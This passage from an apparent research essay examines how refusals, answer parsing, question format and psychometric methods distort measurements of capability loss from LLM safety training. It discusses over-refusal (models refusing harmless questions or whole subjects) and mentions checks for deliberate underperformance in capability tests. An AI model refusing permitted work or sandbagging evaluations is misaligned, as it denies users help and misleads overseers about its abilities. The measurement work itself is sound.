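In the same tests, the program that read the answers searched for any single capital letter, so it recorded a reply beginning "I can determine that..." as the answer "I". With this error, a framework that produced one-letter replies and one that produced long replies scored 48 points apart. Accepting only valid option letters reduced the gap to 15 points.

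The same bug could be especially harmful in a study of safety training, because refusals often begin with "I". The program would record "I can't help with that" as a wrong answer, and the evaluator would not see that the model had refused. Restricting the program to valid letters would not fix this on MMLU-Pro, where the options run from A to J and so include "I".

Finding refusals by keyword is also unreliable. Gringras first used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases, and later compared it with a model judge on 11,622 replies. Agreement between the two methods was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one of five exploratory findings stayed roughly the same with the judge. Among the other four, an apparent 14-point drop in how firmly DeepSeek handled borderline requests became a rise of about 4 points, and the share of cases in which intermediate steps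 seemed to leak information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

How unreadable answers are scored can also change a result. With the map-reduce scaffold, 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice replies were unreadable, compared with 0.3% without it. Counting these replies as wrong gives a loss of 14.7 points, and leaving them out gives a loss of 10.7. For Gemini 3 Pro with a different scaffold, leaving out unreadable replies turns a loss of 1.6 points into a gain of 0.6.

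### Separating refusals from wrong answers

When an evaluator marks refusals as wrong, the score combines two things:

accuracy = share attempted × accuracy when attempting

Suppose a model attempts 98% of the questions before safety training and gets 70% of those right. Afterwards it attempts 90% and gets 72% of those right. Its overall accuracy falls from 68.6% to 64.8%, a safety tax of 3.8 points, even though it is more accurate on the questions it attempts. At the original accuracy, the 8-point drop in questions attempted lowers the score by 5.6 points, and the higher accuracy on the other 90% adds 1.8.

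Reporting only accuracy on attempted questions, which would show a gain of 2 points, can mislead because a model doesn't refuse questions at random (Llama 2 7B refused an entire subject, for example). If the questions that the model refuses are harder than average, its accuracy on the rest rises without any gain in ability. If it had answered 40% of the refused questions correctly, its accuracy on the full test would have been 68.8%, not 72%. If it had answered 90% of them correctly, the figure would have been 73.8%.

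Without more information, an evaluator can only give bounds. The lowest possible accuracy assumes that every refused question would have been wrong, and the highest assumes that every one would have been right:

share attempted × accuracy when attempting ≤ accuracy without refusals ≤ share attempted × accuracy when attempting + share refused

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share attempted | 98% | 90% |
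| Accuracy when attempting | 70% | 72% |
| Lowest possible accuracy without refusals | 68.6% | 64.8% |
| Highest possible accuracy without refusals | 70.6% | 74.8% |

The true loss of ability could therefore be as large as 70.6 − 64.8 = 5.8 points, or the model could have gained as much as 74.8 − 68.6 = 6.2 points. This 12-point range equals the sum of the two refusal shares. Refusals on a tenth of the questions are enough to leave open whether the model lost any ability.

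The range is somewhat narrower on a multiple-choice test with four options, because a model forced to answer would guess about a quarter of the refused questions correctly. This raises the lowest expected accuracy to 69.1% before training and 67.3% after, and the true change lies between a loss of 3.3 points and a gain of 5.7.

An evaluator can learn more by comparing the two checkpoints only on questions that both attempted. This holds question difficulty constant but gives no information about the questions that either checkpoint refused. Another option is to rerun the refused questions. *PentestEval* (2025), a security-testing benchmark, does this and does not count refusals as failures of ability. Models refused in only two of its stages, and in only 6 of the 648 runs of those stages, so the bounds would be less than 1 point apart.

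The same calculation works for whole agentic tasks, including those that Li and Zhao's defended agents refused at the first step. It requires the evaluator to report how many questions or tasks the model attempted. Huang and colleagues did not report this number, so nobody can calculate these bounds for the large losses they found after refusal training.

### Whether a refusal is lost ability

A model's knowledge doesn't help a user whose harmless question it refuses to answer. On this view, the safety tax should include refusals because it should reflect what the model can do for its users. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models refuse at the right times, partly follows this approach. On answerable questions, one of its measures gives credit only if the model attempts an answer and the answer is good. The benchmark reports the share of false refusals separately.

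The opposing view is that ability means what a model could do if it tried. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a model may refuse a question even when it has the relevant knowledge. They gave two small open models the same questions about hazardous subjects in open and multiple-choice form. The models often refused the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, and their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open form as on the others. Those refusals would count as missing knowledge on a free-response test but not on a multiple-choice test.

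In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) tracked refusals across several stages of training. They asked models survey questions about social and political values and scored the answers by how close they were to the average answer of people in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries, with 1 being a perfect match. On the 29 most sensitive questions, the refusal rate of the open model OLMo-32B rose from 9.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the score of the answers it did give went from 0.599 to 0.670 and then 0.667.

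This suggests that later training blocked answers without damaging the knowledge behind them. However, the set of answered questions changed as refusals increased, so the stable score is open to the same selection bias as accuracy on attempted questions. Zahraei and colleagues therefore also calculated the average answer implied by the probabilities the model assigned to all the possible answers when it refused. Across all models, these suppressed answers matched the surveys slightly better (0.718) than the answers the models gave freely (0.690). This difference in average scores did not hold on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. Agreeing with a survey is also different from knowing a fact. The paper also uses "safety tax" in a different sense, to mean how much more often a model refuses sensitive questions than harmless ones.

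False refusals don't necessarily affect scores on ordinary ability tests much. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the wording of refusals in safety-training examples to reduce false refusals, and found negligible differences on MMLU, GSM8K and four other tests. GSM8K requires written answers, so at least one of the tests can detect refusals. But the paper compared models given different versions of safety training, so the results don't show how much ability they all lost relative to the model before training.

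The right way to count refusals depends on what the score is for. A company choosing a model for its customers should count false refusals as failures. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone cause serious harm should not count them as failures, since that person may find a way around the refusals. To study how safety training affects ability, researchers need the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals at both checkpoints, which are enough to calculate either score. In some agentic tasks, refusing is the correct response. *MemRiskBench* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks, counts every refusal as a failure by default but also publishes scores that credit refusals in those cases.

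### Measured safety also depends on the format

The test procedure can also distort the measured gain in safety, which developers usually weigh against the loss of ability. In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2024) wrote each safety question in two versions. The model either answers freely, with GPT-4 judging whether the reply is harmful, or chooses between a good answer and a harmful one. Across 14 models, the average safety score was 95% on the open questions and 51% on the multiple-choice ones.

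Wang, Teng and colleagues also converted 100 ordinary science questions to check whether the models were simply bad at multiple choice. The models averaged 76.2% on these questions with answer options and 81.5% without. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised a safe style of answering without understanding which answers are safe, and call this fake alignment.

The scoring weakens this conclusion. A model passed a multiple-choice safety question only if it chose the good answer in every order of the options the researchers tried. A model that always picked the first option would score 0%, and one that guessed at random on two orders would score 25%. Three of the 14 models scored below 25%, so a preference for one position probably explains part of the gap. The researchers do not describe this requirement for the science questions.

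In a small before-and-after comparison, Wang, Teng and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on safe answers to the open questions. On those questions, the first model rose from 85.3% to 100% and the second from 94.7% to 100%. On the multiple-choice versions, the first rose from 17.3% to 29.3%, while the second fell from 10.7% to 6.7%. The training therefore looks completely successful when measured with open questions, but close to a failure when measured with multiple-choice questions.

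The science results also suggest that free response is not always harder. Gringras found that models did 9 points worse on MMLU without options, but these models did 5 points better on science questions without them. The two tests used different questions, models and graders, and any of these differences could have reversed the result.

### How testers scored refusals in 2026

Many recent models come with safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier that blocks a request before the model can answer. These safeguards leave the model's weights unchanged, so they are not safety training, but they can also lower benchmark scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has more permissive ones. Anthropic generally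 tests Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to measure what ordinary users experience. Any difference between their scores on the same test comes from the safeguards or from chance, not from lost knowledge.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but only about as well with them. In a test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run a campaign to influence public opinion, the fully trained model refused the tasks, so Anthropic measured ability with a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance.

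Even without outside safeguards, models differ in how often they decline to answer. Anthropic found that when answering factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower (the difference was within the margin of error), but a test that counted only correct answers would have shown an improvement.

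Independent testers often have to use the public version of a model. When Claude Fable 5 blocked a benchmark question, they could mark it as failed or send it to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis sent blocked questions to Opus 4.8. This happened on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and the firm published scores that combine the two models' answers.

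The way blocked tasks are scored can noticeably change the result. If Fable 5 would have solved 80% of the blocked tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 60%, using Opus 4.8's answers would lower the overall score by 1.6 points, while marking the tasks as failed would lower it by 6.4.

Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, retested Fable 5 after Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier. The model scored 54.8% on software engineering tasks, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Opus 4.8, which handled the requests the classifier blocked, scored 45.3% on the same benchmark. If Opus 4.8 matched its average score on the tasks it took over, the classifier must have diverted about half of all tasks to cause that drop. Switching models mid-task may also have caused additional failures. Scores on agentic tasks from professional services hardly changed. Since those tasks also take many steps, the loss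 on software engineering seems to have come from the subject of the requests rather than the agentic format.

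## Whether different formats measure the same ability

Even when an evaluator scores every reply correctly, losses in two formats may not be comparable. If a model loses 5 points on a multiple-choice test and 15 on a written one, safety training may have harmed its written answers more than its multiple-choice ones. But the tests may also measure different abilities, or the same ability on different scales, and the training may have changed how scores on one test relate to ability. Researchers in psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and attitudes, have studied these problems for decades because schools and universities often use both kinds of question in one exam.

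The problem also arises when researchers combine results from different tests. They usually express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Nugent (2017) examines the argument that this difference will be equal on two tests only if the tests measure the same underlying ability (construct equivalence), are equally reliable, and do not favour one group over another of equal ability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than random error. For a safety tax, the two groups are the checkpoints before and after safety training.

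Unequal reliability distorts the comparison in a predictable way:

observed difference = true difference × √reliability

If the true loss were 0.50 standard deviations in both formats, a multiple-choice test with a reliability of 0.90 would show a loss of 0.47, and a written test with a reliability of 0.60 would show 0.39. Losses measured in percentage points don't shrink this way, because random error spreads scores out but doesn't change their average. The other two conditions still apply.

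### How to test for construct equivalence

The simplest test is to give the same people both formats and correlate their scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Random error lowers the correlation even between two tests of the same ability, so researchers correct for it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

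With an observed correlation of 0.67 and reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.67 / √0.54 = 0.91. This result depends heavily on the reliability estimates. If the written test's reliability were 0.50 instead of 0.60, the same observed correlation would give a corrected correlation of 1.00, which would suggest that the two formats measure exactly the same ability.

Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations among scores on individual questions, or groups of questions, by a few unobserved abilities called factors. Each question has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly its score depends on that ability. To compare formats, researchers fit one model with a single factor for all questions and another with a separate factor for each format. If the second model fits hardly any better, the formats probably measure the same ability.

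### What studies of students found

Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991), in *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, compared the two formats on the Advanced Placement (AP) exam in computer science, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. They split the students randomly into two halves. In both halves a single factor gave the most parsimonious fit, meaning that a second factor did not improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. This does not show that format had no effect. They suggest that the two kinds of question may require some of the same mental processes, or that a one-year course may give students little chance to become much better at one kind than the other.

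Thissen, Wainer and Wang analysed the computer science and chemistry exams in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?* (1993; journal version 1994). The written sections mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections. However, students' scores on the written questions correlated with each other slightly more than this shared proficiency could explain, so something else, such as skill in setting out an answer, must have affected several written questions at once.

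Whether formats measure the same ability depends more on the exam's subject than these two studies suggest. Wang, Drasgow and Liu (2016), in *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests*, compared ten AP exams, most of them with data from 20,000 students. They then simulated students with known abilities and measured how often two scoring models gave the right final grade. One model assumed a single ability, and the other added a separate skill for each format. The table shows four of the ten exams.

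| Exam | Corrected correlation between formats | Correct grades, single ability | Correct grades, with format skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English Literature, 2010 | 0.78 | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| English Language, 2009 | 0.81 | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| European History, 2009 | 0.92 | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Physics B, 2008 | 0.96 | 76.7% | 77.1% |

Ignoring format in the scoring model caused almost no extra misgrading in physics, but in English it misgraded 4 to 5 more students in every hundred. In *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, a review of written exams in medicine, Hift (2014) cites a similar pattern in American high-school tests, where the correlation between formats was 0.94 in algebra and biology, 0.83 in government and 0.74 in English. Hift concludes that the formats measure essentially the same thing, at least in mathematics, the sciences and medicine.

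In *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items*, a meta-analysis that drew on 67 studies, Michael Rodriguez (2003) found an average correlation of 0.67 between the two formats before correction. Hift reports corrected averages of 0.92 when both formats used the same question stem (the question without its answer options) and 0.85 when they used different stems. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two tests have in common, which is 85% with the same stems and 72% with different ones. Part of the apparent difference between formats is therefore a difference between questions. This is a strong reason to distrust comparisons between, say, GPQA and MATH500, which differ in both format and questions.

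But using the same stem in two formats doesn't guarantee that they are equivalent. In *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, Traub and Fisher (1977) put the same questions in mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension into a written format and two multiple-choice formats, and gave the resulting 12 tests to 199 eighth-grade students. They rejected equivalence only for the written test of verbal comprehension. Their definition of equivalence allowed the formats to differ in scale and amount of random error, so a written test could be much harder than a multiple-choice test and still count as equivalent.

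Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, combined 102 studies and found an average correlation of 0.67 between the formats, the same as Rodriguez's uncorrected figure. Written tests were usually harder, with scores averaging 0.65 standard deviations lower. The gap was 0.52 when both formats used the same question stems and 0.88 when the stems differed. Guessing probably explains some of the gap, since it was 1.51 for true-or-false questions and 0.60 for questions with four or five options, though the true-or-false figure comes from only five results. Breuer and colleagues also found signs that studies with larger gaps were more likely to be published, so the true average may be smaller.

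### A perfect correlation with a loss in one format only

Two formats that correlate highly rank test-takers in nearly the same order, but they may still measure different losses from safety training. For example, five models might each score 20 points lower on written questions than on multiple choice. If safety training then lowered every written score by another 10 points and left the multiple-choice scores unchanged, the two formats would still correlate perfectly, even though only the written scores fell.

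| Model | Multiple choice, before and after | Written, before | Written, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| C | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| E | 90% | 70% | 60% |

The correlation between formats is exactly 1 before safety training and stays 1 afterwards, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't affect a correlation. But the safety tax is zero on the multiple-choice test and 10 points in the other format, so an evaluator who relied on the perfect correlation and ran only the multiple-choice test would miss the whole loss.

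Pooling the scores from before and after safety training would hardly help reveal the loss. The correlation across all ten pairs of scores is 0.94, the same as in high-school algebra and biology, so an evaluator who expected some random error would see nothing unusual. The loss is visible only in the averages, which the student studies of equivalence mostly set aside.

A low correlation between scores on two formats doesn't prove that safety training lowers scores more on one than on the other. The formats could measure quite different abilities, and scores on both could still fall by 5 points.

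### When format changes the gap between two groups

The gap between boys' and girls' test scores in American schools is an example of a group difference that depends on question format. Reardon, Kalogrides and colleagues (2018) studied it in *The Relationship Between Test Item Format and Gender Achievement Gaps on Math and ELA Tests in Fourth and Eighth Grades*, using the state test results of roughly 8 million pupils. Each state chooses its own mixture of multiple-choice and written questions, and boys did better relative to girls in states that relied more on multiple choice. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for gender gaps on other tests, which used the same formats in every state. Format accounted for about a quarter of the state-to-state variation in gender gaps.

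A state could therefore change its measured gender gap by changing its mix of question formats, without any pupil learning more or less. This could happen even though pupils' scores on different formats are highly correlated. Similarly, if safety training affects performance on some formats more than others, a developer could change the measured safety tax by changing the mix of formats.

One proposed explanation for the gender difference is willingness to guess. Breuer and colleagues cite research in which men guessed more often on multiple-choice tests and women left more questions blank. A guess can earn points and a blank answer can't, so two people with equal knowledge can get different scores if one is more willing to answer. This is relevant to language models because refusal training also changes how willing a model is to answer. The format effect may be limited, though. An earlier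 meta-analysis that Breuer and colleagues summarise found little or no difference between men and women in mathematics and science in either format, and an advantage for women of 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations on written language tests.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it relates scores to ability in the same way for different groups or at different times. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of attempts to apply psychological testing to language models, count it among the principles that any sound test must satisfy. In the usual statistical model, each score has three parts:

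score = intercept + loading × ability + random error

The intercept is the average score of a test-taker whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. The loading is the number of points that one extra unit of ability adds. Researchers check for invariance in three steps, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What must stay the same | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | Which abilities each test reflects | Saying that the test still measures the same kind of thing |
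| Same loadings (metric) | Points gained per unit of ability | Comparing differences between test-takers |
| Same intercepts (scalar) | Average score at a given level of ability | Comparing average scores |

A safety tax is a difference in average scores between checkpoints, so all three conditions must hold for each format from one checkpoint to the next. The formats can have different intercepts, because a gap between them like the one Gringras found on MMLU cancels out if it stays constant.

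Different loadings, however, do affect a comparison between formats. Under the guessing assumption behind the chance-corrected score, percent accuracy on four-option questions is 25 + 0.75 × the percentage of answers the model knows, so the intercept is 25 and the loading is 0.75. On a written test without lucky guesses, the intercept is 0 and the loading is 1. Losing 10 percentage points of knowledge would lower the multiple-choice score by 7.5 points and the written score by 10. Correcting for chance puts both tests on the same scale, but only if the model guesses in the same way before and after safety training.

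Random refusals change a test's loading. Suppose safety training makes a model refuse one in five written questions, whether or not it knows the answer. This multiplies its score by 0.8. A model that knew 90% of the answers loses 18 points, and one that knew 50% loses 10, although neither has forgotten anything. A researcher who compared only the losses might conclude that safety training damages stronger models more. Suppose instead that the scoring program began to reject answers to five easy questions on a 100-question test, and that both models could answer all five. Each model would lose 5 points, and only the intercept would change.

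In human studies, too, loadings can match across formats while intercepts differ. Wang, Drasgow and Liu report that Behuniak and colleagues gave students mathematics questions with the same stems in both formats. The written versions were harder, but both formats separated stronger from weaker students about equally well. Such a difference in difficulty distorts a before-and-after comparison only if it changes between checkpoints.

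An evaluator cannot tell from two average scores alone which format has changed. In the example with five models, the more obvious explanation is that ability stayed the same and the written test became 10 points harder. The scores would be the same if every model had lost 10 points of ability and the multiple-choice test had become 10 points easier, perhaps because safety training also taught the models to follow the answer format. Choosing between these explanations requires outside evidence that at least some questions worked the same way before and after safety training, which is why psychometricians also test individual questions.

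### Real change, a shifted scale and a changed concept

Organisational researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to measure whether training programmes had changed people. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976), in *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs*, distinguished alpha, beta and gamma change. For example, a manager might rate her listening skills before and after a course. Alpha change is a real improvement or decline on a scale that has stayed the same. In beta change, the scale shifts. The manager may lower her rating from 7 to 6 because the course has raised her standards, even if she now listens better. In gamma change, she comes to understand "listening" as something different, so the two ratings no longer describe the same thing.

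The three kinds of change correspond roughly to the levels of invariance. If structure, loadings and intercepts all stay the same, a change in the average score is a real change in ability. If loadings or intercepts change, the scale has shifted. A change in structure suggests that the concept being measured has changed.

A model shows real change if it can no longer solve equations it used to solve, and a shifted scale if it solves them as well as before but refuses a fifth of them at random. The SecAlign version of Llama-3.3-70B that Chen and colleagues tested on AgentDojo is closer to a changed concept. It ignored the user's request, which came last in the prompt, so its later score mainly reflected the instruction's position. The difference between its earlier and later scores therefore doesn't measure a loss of skill with tools.

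The loss can matter to a developer either way, because an agent that ignores its user is useless whatever the reason. But each kind of change calls for a different remedy. More practice at using tools would have done little for Chen and colleagues' model, which recovered once they changed the training examples.

### What is known about formats in language models

The broad evidence for language models resembles the evidence for students. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis of ten well-known benchmarks across 156 models. A single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark depended on it strongly:

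| Benchmark | Format | Loading on the general factor |
|---|---|---:|
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 0.83 |
| AIME 2025 | Written answer | 0.87 |
| Terminal-Bench | Agentic | 0.83 |
| τ-Bench | Agentic | 0.82 |

In a model with one factor, the expected correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For GPQA Diamond, this is 0.78 with MMLU-Pro, 0.82 with AIME 2025 and 0.79 with Terminal-Bench. In this model, GPQA is therefore no more closely related to MMLU-Pro, which is also multiple-choice, than to a written test or an agentic one. This is good evidence that the formats draw on a common ability. But the benchmarks also differ in content, and as with the five imaginary models, there can be a strong common factor even when the loss occurs in only one format.

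Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models the same questions in two formats. They adapted Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning in which a person finds the missing piece of a three-by-three grid of patterns. In the text version, each cell contains a string of characters that follows hidden rules, such as having an even number of vowels. The model either picks the missing string from eight options or writes its own. Each model answered 200 questions once in each format. Nine people also answered 15 questions per format, in separate sessions. The last column shows the difference between formats after correcting the multiple-choice score for a one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly.

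| Test-taker | Multiple choice | Written | Difference | Difference after correcting for guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% | +6.5 | +13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% | −17.5 | −11.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% | −13.5 | −9.1 |
| Nine people, average | 43.0% | 44.4% | +1.4 | +9.5 |

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude, on weak evidence, that sensitivity to format is more a property of models than of the task. People's raw scores were almost the same in both formats, but after correcting for guessing, people did nearly 10 points better on the written version, a difference about as large as Grok 4 Fast's in the other direction. The table also compares individual models with the average of nine people. Some of them did better with options and others without, and these differences cancel in the average. With only 15 questions per format, one person's two scores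 would often differ by 15 or 20 points by chance, so the study can't establish how much format affects individuals.

The written version was also scored more leniently in one respect, because a program accepted any string that obeyed the rules, while the multiple-choice version had only one correct option. A lucky guess was therefore possible in both formats.

The differences between models are more convincing. With 200 questions in each format, GPT-5's gain of 6.5 points could be chance, but the other two models' losses are too large to be chance. Format also changed the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 with the options shown and 22 points lower without them. An evaluator who assumed that a written test lowers every model's score by the same number of points would be badly wrong here.

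Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers ran the models. They turned off written-out reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast, where it had been using up the output limits, but left it on for GPT-5. In a separate experiment with four models, turning off reasoning consistently raised multiple-choice scores but had mixed effects on written scores. Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that long reasoning gives a model more chances to be misled by the wrong options.

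That experiment matters for safety training because Jeung and colleagues found that training on short refusals can also shorten a model's reasoning. On questions like these, shorter reasoning could raise the multiple-choice score without changing the written score, so the difference between formats would change even though the model's knowledge had not. On GPQA, however, cutting off the reasoning lowered the score, so the direction of the effect depends on the test.

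### What does not carry over from people to models

Ye and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether a construct means the same thing for a language model as for a person. They are mainly concerned with traits such as personality and values, but the same doubt applies to the link between choosing an answer and writing one. Students usually learn both skills in the same course, which Bennett and colleagues suggested could explain why one factor was enough. Safety training separates the two skills much more than a school course does, because it directly changes which replies a model writes. A model trained to decline dangerous requests may also refuse to convert gallons to litres, which a student taught to decline such requests would still do.

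The correlations also come from different kinds of samples. The students who take an AP exam are separate people, most of whom have taken a similar course. Many of the 156 models are close relatives with shared training data or a common starting model, so they provide less independent evidence than 156 people would. The models also range from weak to very strong, which raises correlations. Suppose two tests each measure a common ability plus a skill specific to the format, and that the format-specific skill has a standard deviation of 5 points across models. If the common ability has a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 0.94. Among similar models, where the common ability has a standard deviation of only 5 points, it is 0.50. Two checkpoints of one model are usually much more alike than a random pair of models, so the correlation across the whole market is weak evidence of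 how closely the formats would agree on them.

Human results are also a poor guide to which version of a test will be harder for a model. Haznitrama and colleagues compared people and models on two other tests, one of spatial memory and one of adapting to changing rules. People largely agreed on which conditions were difficult. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, showed a similar pattern, while the other eight had close to zero or negative agreement with people. A written question that is no harder for students than its multiple-choice version may still be much harder for a model.

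The samples are also much smaller than those psychometricians rely on. Haznitrama and colleagues consider more than 100 models necessary for a valid factor analysis, but Huang and colleagues measured the safety tax in three models, and Chen and colleagues in four. Neither group could have tested measurement invariance the way researchers do with 20,000 students. Evaluators of models do have one advantage, because they can give the same checkpoint the same question in every format as often as they like. Each attempt can start from a blank conversation, whereas a student would remember the question.

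## Testing single items for format-specific loss

Psychometricians test individual questions or tasks, called items, for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if two groups matched on ability get it right at different rates. If the safety-trained checkpoint did worse on written items than its results on other items would predict, that would be evidence of a format-specific loss.

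### DIF and a plain difference in ability

Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from impact, an overall difference in results between two groups. Impact can occur without DIF. Suppose low-ability people answer an item correctly 30% of the time and high-ability people 70% of the time, regardless of group. A group of 20 low-ability and 80 high-ability people will average 62%, and a group with the opposite mix will average 38%. The groups differ by 24 points, but people of equal ability have the same chance of success in either group, so the item has no DIF.

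Analysts usually match people by their score on the whole test. The *DIF primer* from ETS, an American testing organisation that uses these methods on its own exams, warns that matching is imperfect when a test covers several skills. On a mathematics test with many algebra questions and few geometry questions, people with equal totals are well matched in algebra but perhaps not in geometry. A fair geometry question can then show DIF.

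If safety training harmed only the skill of writing answers, written items on a mostly multiple-choice test would behave in the same way. An evaluator of safety training wants to find exactly that result, though an exam board might dismiss it as a false alarm. The evaluator could match the checkpoints on multiple-choice items alone, using them as anchor items, which are the items assumed to work alike for both groups.

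### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The standard test for DIF compares odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Holland and Thayer (1988), in *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied a method from medical statistics to test items. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability, compares the groups within each band, and combines the results:

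odds ratio = Σ (earlier right × later wrong / band total) ÷ Σ (later right × earlier wrong / band total)

Suppose each checkpoint takes a test 200 times, and the evaluator sorts the runs into two bands by their scores on the anchor items. One free-response item gives these results:

| Band | Earlier, right | Earlier, wrong | Later, right | Later, wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
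| High | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

Each band contains 200 answers. The low band contributes 40 × 80 / 200 = 16 to the numerator and 20 × 60 / 200 = 6 to the denominator. The high band contributes the same amounts, so the odds ratio is 32 / 12 = 2.67. Among runs with similar anchor scores, the earlier checkpoint's odds of answering correctly were 2.67 times the later one's.

ETS converts the odds ratio to its own scale:

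ETS value = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio) = −2.35 × 0.98 = −2.3

A negative value means that the item is harder for the second group, here the later checkpoint. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the usual categories, which ignore the sign:

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B, intermediate | At least 1 and significantly different from 0, but not in category C |
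| C, large | At least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 |

Values of 1 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9. If the earlier checkpoint answers an item correctly half the time, the later one would have to fall to about 40% to reach a value of 1, or about 35% to reach 1.5.

The example item is in category C because its value of 2.3 has a standard error of about 0.54. But the category also depends on the number of answers. With the same percentages, the item would be in category B if each checkpoint had 25 runs in each band instead of 100, and in category A if it had 10. *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* proposes rescaling the significance test to a standard sample of 100. The minimum effect sizes in the ETS rules are especially useful for language models, because a model can take a test thousands of times, which would make even trivial differences statistically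 significant.

Exam boards face a similar before-and-after problem when they use shared questions to put two versions of an exam on one scale. In *A Mantel-Haenszel Procedure in Test Equating*, Michaelides uses the same statistic to check whether those questions still work the same way for both groups of examinees.

### Losses that depend on ability

In the example, the odds ratio is 2.67 in both bands. Psychometricians call this uniform DIF. In non-uniform DIF, the gap between the groups changes with ability, and the combined odds ratio may not show it at all. Suppose the results in the low band had been reversed, with the earlier checkpoint right 20 times and the later one 40 times. The gain in the low band would cancel the loss in the high band, giving a combined odds ratio of exactly 1 and an ETS value of 0. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) notes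 that the Mantel-Haenszel method is not designed to detect non-uniform DIF.

Swaminathan and Rogers had introduced a more general test in 1990, using logistic regression. As Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, sets it out, the full model is

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × group + β₃ × ability × group

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and group is coded 0 for the earlier checkpoint and 1 for the later. An analyst tests for uniform DIF by checking whether adding the β₂ term improves the fit, and for non-uniform DIF by checking whether then adding the β₃ term improves it further. If ability is coded 0 in the low band and 1 in the high band, the original example gives β₂ = −0.98 and β₃ = 0. The reversed example gives β₂ = +0.98 and β₃ = −1.96, so the regression detects the effect that the odds ratio missed.

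Non-uniform DIF is likely after safety training, because random refusals reduce the odds of success by a larger factor for strong models than for weak ones. If models refuse a fifth of written questions at random, the odds fall by a factor of 3.5 for a model that used to succeed 90% of the time, but by a factor of only 1.5 for one that used to succeed half the time.

In simulations with 41 items and 100 to 500 test-takers per group, Paek found that testing for one kind of DIF worked better than testing for both kinds at once. An evaluator who expects refusals of this sort should therefore test β₃ separately.

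### Judged scores with several levels

Essays and agentic tasks often earn partial credit, so an answer is not simply right or wrong. Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo (1997), in *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items*, examined several measures for such items. One is the standardised mean difference, which compares average scores within each band and weights the bands by their share of the later group:

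mean difference = Σ share of later group in band × (later average − earlier average)

effect size = mean difference / standard deviation of the item's scores

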